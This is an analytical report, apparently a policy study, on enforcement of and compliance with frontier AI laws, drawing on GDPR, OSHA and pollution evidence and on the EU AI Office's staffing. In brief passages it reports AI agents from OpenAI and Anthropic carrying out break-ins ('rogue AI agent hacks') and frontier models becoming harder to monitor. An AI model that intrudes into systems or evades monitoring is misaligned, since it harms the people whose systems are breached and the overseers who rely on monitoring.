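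The filter changed how the product worked, so it counts as a behavioral effect. Whether it reduced harm is much less clear. In Anthropic's tests, eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration that had caused the alarm, which showed how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

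The suspension is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), about $11.5 billion in the second, which included the suspension's first 19 days, and $17 billion in the third. Its other models kept running, and revenue was growing so fast that a loss of a few hundred million dollars wouldn't show up in quarterly totals.

The risk to the company's stock market listing was more serious. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared one forecaster's estimates before and after the order. The median forecast for Anthropic's market value after listing didn't fall, but the low end of the range dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the order, the forecaster thought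 half to three-quarters of the damage had been undone, and Anthropic went public in November. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that a company about to sell shares would settle quickly because the order mattered mainly as a sign that the government could switch off its best product again.

This leverage is far greater than any fine in the frontier AI laws, but it doesn't belong in every estimate of U, because Anthropic hadn't broken an AI safety rule and the government used a general power at its discretion. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a developer "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. A future company might challenge such an order in court. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the episode turned the federal government's voluntary framework for frontier models into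 licensing in practice. If so, an analyst should expect much higher compliance with federal requests than their legal force suggests. The episode is weak evidence about compliance with SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because the federal officials who hold this power have no duty to enforce state law and may not want to.

### Evidence from inspections and publicity

The best evidence on enforcement comes from workplace safety and pollution. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study of California's workplace safety agency, which picked some of its inspection sites in dangerous industries at random. They compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Because the selection was random, the inspected workplaces were unlikely to have been safer or more dangerous than the others to begin with. Inspections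 reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The study is especially useful because it measured injuries, which a firm cannot reduce merely by writing better documents, though it can report fewer of them.

Publicity about fines can influence firms that no inspector visits. From 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about fines above a certain size, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, published in 2020, Johnson compared what happened around workplaces fined just above the cutoff and just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one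 press release did.

Van der Noll and Baarsma, by contrast, found that the amount of publicity made no significant difference to managers' answers. But they asked about a manager's own firm, while Johnson measured what other firms did. Other firms also learn from a press release that the regulator is active and what it punishes, which may matter more than the embarrassment. Johnson's evidence is stronger because he observed real workplaces.

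Pollution enforcement has similar effects. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the empirical research and concluded that inspections and sanctions significantly cut emissions and reduce later violations, both at the plant concerned and at others. One of the larger effects comes from Shimshack and Michael Ward, who found in 2005 that an additional fine against a US pulp and paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's tougher reputation. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

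The direction of these results probably carries over to frontier AI, but the sizes don't. Three differences matter:

- **Number of firms.** A press release can do the work of 210 inspections only where there are many workplaces to influence. Ten frontier developers would all hear about the first fine anyway.
- **Knowledge.** An inspector may find a hazard that the owner of a small factory had overlooked. Frontier developers usually know more about their models than the regulator does, so a visit would teach them less.
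- **Wealth.** A $40,000 fine can hurt a small employer. A frontier developer would barely notice it and can afford to spend years in court over a much larger one.

The regulator's reputation should matter at least as much as it did for paper mills. No frontier developer has much experience of how the AI Office or California's Attorney General will behave, so they will all learn a lot from the first case. It makes sense to estimate U separately with and without such a case. Suppose U is 0.4 while nobody has paid a fine and would rise to 0.6 after the first serious one, and there is a 30% chance of one before the period of interest. The average is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins could be that first case. If it ended without consequences, developers would probably conclude that they had less to fear, and U might fall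 below 0.4.

### What compliance costs, and whether AI will make it cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes the administrative costs of complying, such as preparing required reports, from the substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. It also counts opportunity costs, meaning what the firm would have earned by using the same people and money elsewhere. The paper cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks.

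O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, both expect AI to make many of these tasks cheap. AI systems could run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and draft the notices to regulators. But a shorter version of their argument, *AI Will Automate Compliance* (2026), lists costs that may not fall much. Some rules may require human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Better AI also doesn't reduce the cost of a rule that makes a developer wait several months before releasing a model's weights.

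Automation would therefore cut the cost of some duties more than others, which could move U and substance (S) in opposite directions. Suppose a rule requires documents that cost €15 million and a waiting period that costs €35 million, and a developer expects to lose €40 million if it ignores both. Complying costs €50 million, so it ignores them. If AI then cuts the cost of the documents by 80%, complying costs €38 million and the developer obeys. But the documents alone now cost only €3 million, so if the regulator looks only at documents, the developer has good reason to produce them and skip the wait. An analyst who raises U because compliance is getting cheaper should check which part of the duty is getting cheaper.

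O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do the compliance work. In their example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would start after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify covered models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. They admit that a reluctant administration could delay the finding. Anyone estimating the effect of such a rule has to multiply the effect it would have in force by the chance that it is in force. If that chance is 40% for 2029, a rule that would change 20% of the relevant conduct has an expected effect of 8% that year.

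### When a weak rule reduces safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that in theory a weak rule can make products less safe. Their simplest model has two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. It rests on four premises:

1. **Safety is a single number.** The general developer raises it from zero to b₀. The specialist then raises it further, to b₁, or leaves it alone.
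2. **Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.** In the example used here, the developer pays b₀² and the specialist pays (b₁ − b₀)².
3. **Safer products earn more.** Revenue equals b₁, and the two companies share it. Suppose each gets half.
4. **Nobody breaks the rules.** The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and a company that can't profit by meeting it leaves the market.

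Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, because going further would cost more than the extra revenue it brings. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even without help. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the specialist does all the work at a cost of 0.16, receives 0.2 in revenue and makes a profit of 0.04. The developer also receives 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing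 as before. At 0.5 or above, the minimum is at least as high as the unregulated level, so the rule can't reduce safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists however the two companies share the revenue, and that suitable minimums for both companies can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each company spends 0.25 and receives 0.5, so its profit rises to 0.25 while safety doubles. The companies couldn't reach this result on their own, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping short of 1. A company might therefore sincerely ask for regulation that binds its business partners as well as itself, which is another reason not to assume that a bill is weak because industry supports it.

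The result depends heavily on the premises. The third is probably the most doubtful, because customers often can't see how safe a model is, and a safeguard that blocks harmless requests may reduce sales. Rules also backfire in simulations of a version in which companies invest in performance too, but the researchers chose the costs and revenues there as well. Under the fourth premise, no company gambles on escaping detection, which is the choice Becker's model describes. The model also has only one general developer, so the specialist can't switch to a safer competitor. None of the model is based on observed behavior, so it can't be used to estimate how often rules backfire or by how much.

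The theorem also concerns rules that fall only on the specialist. The EU and the three American states put their frontier duties on the companies that build the models, so the theorem doesn't predict that those duties will backfire. It is more relevant to proposals that would regulate only the uses of AI and not model developers. For such a proposal, an analyst should check whether the model developer currently does safety work that the rule would let it pass to its customers. If so, the estimate needs a negative term, because a gap (G) of zero would otherwise suggest that the rule has no effect when it could reduce safety.

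## Measuring whether the regulator can enforce

The formula for the expected penalty requires three numbers that no regulator publishes: the chance of detecting a violation, the chance of punishing it once detected, and the delay before the violator pays. An analyst can estimate them from the regulator's enforcement capacity, meaning its staff, skills, money, legal powers, information and independence, relative to its workload. Staff, skills and information mostly affect detection, while money, powers and independence mostly affect whether a detected violation leads to a sanction.

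Regulators often have capacity that they don't use, so for each indicator an analyst should record both what the regulator has and what it has recently done with it. For legal powers, this means listing the powers in the statute and the dates on which the regulator used each one.

| Indicator | Where to find it | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff per regulated firm | Annual reports, budgets, answers to parliamentary questions | Totals include people who do other work, and sometimes posts nobody has filled |
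| Share of staff with technical skills | Parliamentary answers, job advertisements | A technical background may have nothing to do with frontier models |
| Budget against firms' legal spending | Annual budgets, court records | Firms rarely publish legal spending, so lawsuits are a rough substitute |
| Power to demand documents and test models | The statute | The regulator may have nobody who can run the test |
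| Independent information | Statistics on complaints, tips and incident reports | Volume can rise while usefulness falls |
| Time from complaint to decision | Decisions and case lists | Averages leave out cases that are still open |
| Fines imposed against fines collected | Registers of fines | An unpaid fine may be under appeal |
| Independence from political pressure | Budget decisions, appointments, behavior under threat | Formal independence doesn't protect a budget |

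### Calibrating on the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and has the longest enforcement record of any major EU technology law. National data protection authorities enforce it, and when a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its European headquarters takes the lead. Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator of one small country leads many of the biggest cases. According to the law firm CMS, the Irish regulator has imposed nine of the ten largest GDPR fines.

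According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish regulator had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million in funding. It received 16,160 new cases and concluded 11,734, about 4,400 fewer. These workload figures are hard to interpret because so many of the cases are small. For example, half of the 6,521 data breaches that organizations reported came from sending letters or emails to the wrong person.

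Counting fines can be just as misleading. *Clarity in action* (2026), the annual report of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, lists 2,161 fines for 2025, worth €1.16 billion. (Its text gives a slightly lower total, but the national figures add up to the higher one.) Slovakia imposed 542, averaging about €865, while Ireland imposed four, averaging €133 million and making up 46% of the total value. France accounted for another 42%. For frontier AI, where a few rich companies matter most, the Irish record is far more relevant than the Slovak one.

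The campaign group noyb, which files many privacy complaints itself, calculated that 1.3% of data protection authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and 0.26% in Ireland (*Data Protection Day*, 2025). Neither number is a good estimate of the chance that a frontier developer is fined for a violation, because the cases include many minor complaints, and authorities can resolve many of those without a fine.

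**More money and staff have not reliably produced more decisions.** Most data protection authorities are short of both, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. But noyb points out that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 213 staff in early 2024 (Euronews 2025) and grew by almost 40% in two years. Its *Fines* list shows eight fines in 2022, seven in 2023, five in 2024 and four in 2025. New staff may not affect these totals for years because inquiries take so long, and later cases may be harder. Still, an analyst who expected enforcement to grow in proportion to staff would have been badly wrong so far.

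**Big inquiries take about five years.** The Irish regulator opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025. The inquiry numbers in its list of fines appear to give the month each case opened (TikTok's is IN-21-9-2). If so, the four inquiries that ended in fines in 2025 took between 3.6 and 6.4 years, and five years on average. Simple cases can be slow too. Austrian law gives the national authority six months to decide a complaint, but noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* describes three-year waits over illegal cookie banners.

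For frontier AI, the delay matters mainly because most models are obsolete long before five years have passed, and an order to fix one by then would change nothing. The discount rate matters less, because at a 10% annual return, a fine paid after five years still costs the company 62% of its face value.

**Companies have paid about 0.5% of the Irish fines.** By April 2026, the regulator had imposed €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. Every larger fine was under appeal, including WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect it during an appeal. Most of the unpaid money is therefore delayed rather than lost. In June 2026, the Irish High Court upheld the findings against TikTok and the regulator's right to fine it, but left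 the amount of the €530 million fine for a later judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The delay reflects how much the companies can spend on litigation. The European Data Protection Board was a party to 15 cases in the EU courts in 2025, and Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp brought nine of them. The Board's whole budget that year was €8.8 million. The Irish regulator's annual funding is about 5% of the TikTok fine, so TikTok could rationally spend more on contesting that one decision than the regulator spends in a year on all its work.

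Counting fines also leaves out changes that a regulator obtains without a penalty. Before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Agent feature in the EU in July 2025, the Irish regulator reviewed the company's risk assessment, asked for a demonstration and obtained clearer information for users. But such dialogue may also be a way to avoid confrontation. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that 83% of cross-border complaints in Ireland ended in "amicable resolution" and that the Board had overturned 75% of the regulator's decisions on violations in European cases because it wanted tougher enforcement (Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech*). The Board overturned none of the regulator's decisions in 2025.

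Enforcement of the EU's rules for GPAI models differs from this record in two ways. The European Commission enforces those rules itself, so a company can't choose its regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters. And under the EU treaties, an appeal against a Commission fine doesn't automatically suspend it, so companies usually have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Irish delays are therefore a warning that the AI Office could also be slow, but the 0.5% payment rate isn't a reliable estimate of the share of its fines that would be paid.

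### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team, 38 in the AI safety team and the rest in four other teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the GPAI Code of Practice. If those are the firms the office must supervise, it has 5.4 staff per firm counting everyone, 2.7 counting the two enforcement teams (compliance and safety) and 1.4 counting the safety team alone. The last figure is the most useful for technical duties such as model evaluation.

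The Commission has asked for 38 more posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes them as a team the EU was already adding, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget procedure. Until that procedure is complete, an analyst should count 145 staff, not 183. Approved posts can also stay empty for a long time. In autumn 2025, the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). By the following July, it had grown by 20 at most. If it filled the same share of the 38 posts, it would add about 22 people.

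Low pay is one reason the EU AI Office struggles to hire technical staff. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's recent job postings, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment also takes months, staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people left the office in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute, which then had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical, but no law to enforce.

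The office has more technical skill than its size suggests. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Data protection authorities have often had less technical expertise. An older report by the browser company Brave found that only 3% of the UK privacy regulator's 680 staff, or about 20 people, worked on technology privacy (ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*).

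### Staff time per model

Dividing staff by firms doesn't show how closely the office can examine any one model. For that, an analyst needs an estimate of working time:

days per model = staff × share of time spent supervising models × working days per year ÷ models

If each person works 220 days a year and spends half of them on particular models, and the rest on guidance, meetings, recruitment and other duties, the safety team's 38 people have 4,180 days a year for work on models. The table compares this with two larger teams, one with all 38 requested posts added and one with 160 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended 160 as the minimum for GPAI supervision by 2030. The figure of 30 models is a guess for today. The other two columns use the forecast, described in the section on coverage, that between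 103 and 306 models will have crossed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

| Staff supervising models | Days a year | Days per model if 30 | Days per model if 103 | Days per model if 306 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 4,180 | 139 | 41 | 14 |
| 76 | 8,360 | 279 | 81 | 27 |
| 160 | 17,600 | 587 | 171 | 58 |

If a thorough evaluation takes five people three months, or about 275 days of work, the present team could do 15 a year if it did nothing else. That would cover half of the models now but only one in seven, or one in twenty, by the end of 2028. These figures understate what the office can do about the models that matter most, because many models above the threshold will be old or far from the frontier. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organization that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If the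 office evaluated ten models a year, the present team could spend 418 days of work on each.

The office can also hire outside experts, although Christoph notes that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models independently. AI tools may help it read documents faster. But the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws, gives the office more AI systems to supervise.

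An analyst can use the same arithmetic to estimate the chance of detection separately for each duty. Checking whether a company has published a document takes minutes, so the regulator is almost certain to detect a failure to publish. Checking whether a company ran its evaluations properly could take weeks per model, so the regulator will be much less likely to detect a violation, particularly by a developer outside the top few.

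### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Before August 2026, the office had to rely on developers' goodwill. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI offered access voluntarily, while Anthropic came under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic agreed in June, after months of EU requests (The Next Web). A good test of the new powers is whether a developer grants the next such request within days.

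The office's formal powers escalate from demanding documents, through evaluating a model, to having it withdrawn. For evaluations, the office can bring in independent experts and ask for source code. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider and make the provider's promises legally binding. A company that refuses a request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone. Christoph gives the maximum fine for these failures as 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum as for other breaches. A lower cap would make it cheaper for a company with something serious to hide to refuse to answer.

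The office took the first step on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, by sending formal requests for information to GPAI providers, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to selected developers and asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed the requests without naming the recipients, and explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of the developers that did not receive one.

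The second step concerned the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Commission was already talking to both companies on July 31 (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By November it had asked them how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

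This is a fairly quick start, but requests for information are only the mildest enforcement step, and they depend on honest answers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. The groups say that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask for the capacity to verify such things as compute use and evaluation results. They want tougher enforcement and may overstate the weakness, but the TikTok case supports them. In April 2025, the month the Irish regulator decided that case, it learned from TikTok itself that some European data had been stored in China, which contradicted the evidence the company had given during the inquiry.

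The closest precedent for the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect and then against several other platforms, but fined none of them in the first year. The same pace would mean formal proceedings against an AI developer by early 2027 and probably no fine before August 2027. However, the platform team has about seven times as many people as the AI safety team. By late 2025 it had 270 staff and a budget of €55 million (TheStory.ie's *DPC looked for extra €10 million in funding* (2025)). The AI Office also describes "technical compliance dialogues" as part of its approach, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so sanctions may come more slowly.

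### Political pressure

Independence is the hardest indicator to score because most pressure on regulators is hidden, though some is visible in their funding. The Irish regulator is formally independent, but in 2025 Ireland's Department of Public Expenditure told it to pause recruitment for four to six weeks. The regulator asked for a budget increase of about €10 million for 2026 and got €3 million.

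The main pressure on the AI Office comes from Washington. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, said the EU would pay "a very big price" and threatened "substantial" tariffs. Most leading frontier developers are American, and the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. The people deciding on a fine therefore have to consider how retaliatory tariffs could hurt European carmakers or farmers, which a national privacy regulator seldom has to do.

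It is hard to tell how much the threats matter. They came after the Commission announced the Google fine, so the fine doesn't show how the Commission acts under threat. The requests of August 24 came after the threats, but asking questions carries little political risk. Fines and orders to withdraw a model are the steps most likely to provoke retaliation, so any reduction in the estimated chance of enforcement because of politics should apply mainly to them.

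The invented developer from the previous section faced a 5% chance of the maximum fine, or an expected fine of €30 million. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the Commission would shelve such a fine to avoid a trade dispute. The chance of being fined falls to 3%, and the expected fine to €18 million. Of the three duties compared in that section, writing the report and running the extra evaluation still cost less than the expected fine, and delaying a launch by four weeks still costs more. The lower expected fine changes the developer's decision only for duties that cost between €18 million and €30 million. The effect would be much bigger if the trade threats stopped enforcement altogether.

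### Tips from insiders

A small regulator that relies on companies' own accounts needs other sources of information. Outside complaints have been a very productive source for GDPR enforcement. By the privacy group noyb's count, its cases led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. But complaints are becoming easier to write. The Irish regulator received 45% more of them in 2025 and attributes part of the added volume and complexity to people using AI. The increase may leave it with less time for the important complaints.

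Employees can see whether a frontier developer cut an internal evaluation short, while outsiders can see only what the developer publishes and what its models do in public. The best evidence on tips from insiders comes from American securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. Ho and Honigsberg report that it had awarded more than $1 billion since 2011 and received more than 26,000 tips, over 12,000 of them in 2021 alone. At those rates, the awards imply that tips contributed to between $3.3 billion and $10 billion in collected sanctions, but they don't show how much of that the SEC would have collected without the tips.

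AI laws offer whistleblowers protection and confidentiality instead of money. The AI Office launched a confidential whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers from retaliation. A reward modeled on the SEC's would work poorly in California, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the penalty for a single SB 53 violation can't. Even 30% of $1 million would be little to someone who earns several times that. In the EU, 10% of a €600 million fine would be €60 million, although an SEC-style program pays only from money the regulator has collected.

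Without rewards, what matters is how many people know and how willing each of them is to speak. If 20 employees know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

If each of 20 employees has a 5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 0.64. This estimate is optimistic because it treats their decisions as independent, when loyalty or fear of a lawsuit tends to affect colleagues in the same way.

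The same method combines different sources of detection. Suppose the AI Office has a 10% chance of finding a skipped evaluation in a company's documents, a tip has a 15% chance of revealing it, and outside researchers or journalists have a 10% chance:

P(detection) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.31

The tips raise the figure from 0.19 to 0.31. Doubling the chance that the office's own staff find the problem, from 10% to 20%, would raise it further, to 0.39. So a working channel for insiders could raise the figure more than doubling the staff's success rate would, and would cost much less.

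### California, New York and Illinois

California divides enforcement between Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives developers' reports, and the Attorney General, who sues. For Cal OES, the useful indicators are how many reports arrive, how many come from someone other than the developer, and how quickly a serious one reaches the Attorney General. SB 53 requires Cal OES to accept incident reports from the public too, and to publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The first summary should be the best evidence yet on whether the reporting duty produces information. A low number of reports would be weak evidence of how many incidents happened, because the definition of an incident is narrow enough to have excluded the Hugging Face breach.

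The Attorney General's office has shown that it can act without a mandatory report. In August 2026, Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence, so California used a compulsory power about as early as the EU did. His office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

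SB 53 alone gives the state little incentive to sue. If six lawyers and technical experts work on a case for two years at $250,000 a year each, the state spends $3 million to win at most $1 million per violation. The Attorney General might still sue to set an example, or combine many violations in one case. But he can also use other laws, such as consumer protection law, and a case against a frontier developer is more likely to rest on those, alone or alongside SB 53. An analyst estimating induced compliance (U) for SB 53 should therefore assume that an investigation is more likely than the size of the fines suggests, but keep the expected SB 53 penalty small. SB 53 also gives the state no power to test a model, so the state will detect violations mostly through documents, employees and incidents that become public.

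New York's design is more promising on resources. Its new office is part of an agency with experience supervising banks and insurers. Developers fund the office, so it is less exposed to annual budget cuts than the Irish regulator, though they will have a reason to complain about every hire. The act is not yet in force, so for now an analyst can measure only whether the office has a head, how many technical people it has hired and whether it has proposed any rules. Two or three technical staff by spring would be a poor sign for an office meant to judge frameworks "in detail."

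In Illinois, the compulsory audits will give the state information it would otherwise need its own experts to collect. But the developer chooses and pays the auditors, so the audits' usefulness will depend on how often the auditors report a material departure from the law and whether the state acts when they do.

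## What the GDPR changed in company behavior

The GDPR requires organizations that handle personal data about people in the EU to have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent. They must collect no more data than they need, keep it secure, and let people see, correct and delete it. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that target people there. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

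Companies had two years to prepare before the GDPR began to apply on May 25, 2018. Researchers have since measured changes in the data companies store, the trackers on their websites and in their apps, and their consent notices. The results differ so much by type of behavior that a single compliance rate would mean very little.

Companies were already subject to a good deal of data protection law before the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, describes the GDPR as extending and refining a 1995 directive. Since 2009, websites had also needed consent for most tracking cookies, the small files that let a company recognize a returning browser, but many ignored this requirement. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a four-year study in which 49% of websites set cookies before getting consent and the share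 in violation didn't fall. The GDPR added a stricter definition of consent, new duties such as reporting data breaches, and much larger maximum fines. The maximum had previously ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022).

### How researchers isolate the effect

The standard method is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure a practice before and after the law takes effect, in companies the law covers and in similar companies it doesn't. They assume that, without the law, the covered companies would have changed as much as the others did.

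Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, used the method to study trackers, pieces of software that collect data about people across different websites. They followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. The average EU site had 16.61 trackers before the GDPR and 22.77 after it, while the average non-EU site went from 9.26 to 19.37:

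effect = (22.77 − 16.61) − (19.37 − 9.26) = −3.95

Trackers on the EU sites increased by 37%, but those sites would have ended up with 26.7 each if they had added as many as the non-EU sites did. By that comparison, the GDPR reduced trackers by about four per site, or 15%, even though the law would seem to have failed if we looked only at the EU sites.

The size of the effect depends on whether EU sites would otherwise have added the same number of trackers as non-EU sites or grown by the same proportion. The non-EU sites added ten trackers each, which doubled their number. If the EU sites would have doubled theirs too, they would have had about 35, and the GDPR cut tracking by a third. In a larger sample of 29,735 sites, Miller and colleagues found a much smaller reduction of about one tracker per site. The doubling is also a little suspicious, because Peukert and colleagues' data show the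 use of outside web technology growing by only 6% in the year before the GDPR. The monitoring tool may have started recognizing more trackers. All of Miller and colleagues' checks found a reduction, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not.

Comparisons like this are unreliable if companies change their practices worldwide. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and sorted them by the location of the company and its audience. The table shows the immediate change in how many other companies' domains each site contacted and how many of those set a cookie.

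| Company | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites with no legal reason to change still cut the number of outside domains they contacted by 2.2%. If the GDPR caused this, a researcher who uses those sites as the control group will subtract it and report an effect of 5.4% instead of the true 7.6%. These sites also made up 62% of the sample, so they account for about 37% of the total early reduction. An estimate that multiplied coverage (C), the gap (G), induced compliance (U) and substance (S) would leave out their share. But within six months, these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the deadline.

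Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, concluded that no clean control group existed, so they made a simple before-and-after comparison, which they trust mainly for the first weeks. They found that sites with few EU visitors cut about twice as many outside vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. They suspect this is because a site with few EU visitors still risks a fine of 4% of its worldwide revenue.

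A privacy law can also change what researchers can measure. If a web analytics company counts only visitors who accept cookies, its figures will drop when people start refusing, even if just as many people visit. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that website use fell after the GDPR and checked the result against data that didn't depend on consent. The two estimates were statistically indistinguishable, so the drop was probably real. Tracker counts have a similar weakness. Researchers usually collect them with an automated browser that never clicks "accept," so if sites began waiting for permission before tracking, the count would fall even though the sites still tracked everyone who agreed. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of this in 2018, because hardly any sites waited.

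Other events may have affected tracking in the same months. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, broke in March 2018, and new versions of Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox restricted tracking cookies that autumn. When Miller and colleagues left out March to June 2018, their estimate rose slightly, from 3.9 trackers to 4.5, so the scandal probably doesn't explain the estimated effect.

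### Data that companies store and process

The GDPR's largest lasting effect was on the amount of data companies keep. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses a global cloud provider's records of tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. It compares companies operating only in the EU with similar ones in the same industries operating only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR, the EU companies stored 26% less data than the US ones and did 15% less computing. The difference grew steadily over the first seven quarters, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*.

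A company can't store less data through paperwork alone, so S should be high here. Demirer and colleagues got similar results when they left out companies that used several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which tend to have no computing outside the cloud. These checks make it less likely that the drop in stored data came from EU companies moving it elsewhere.

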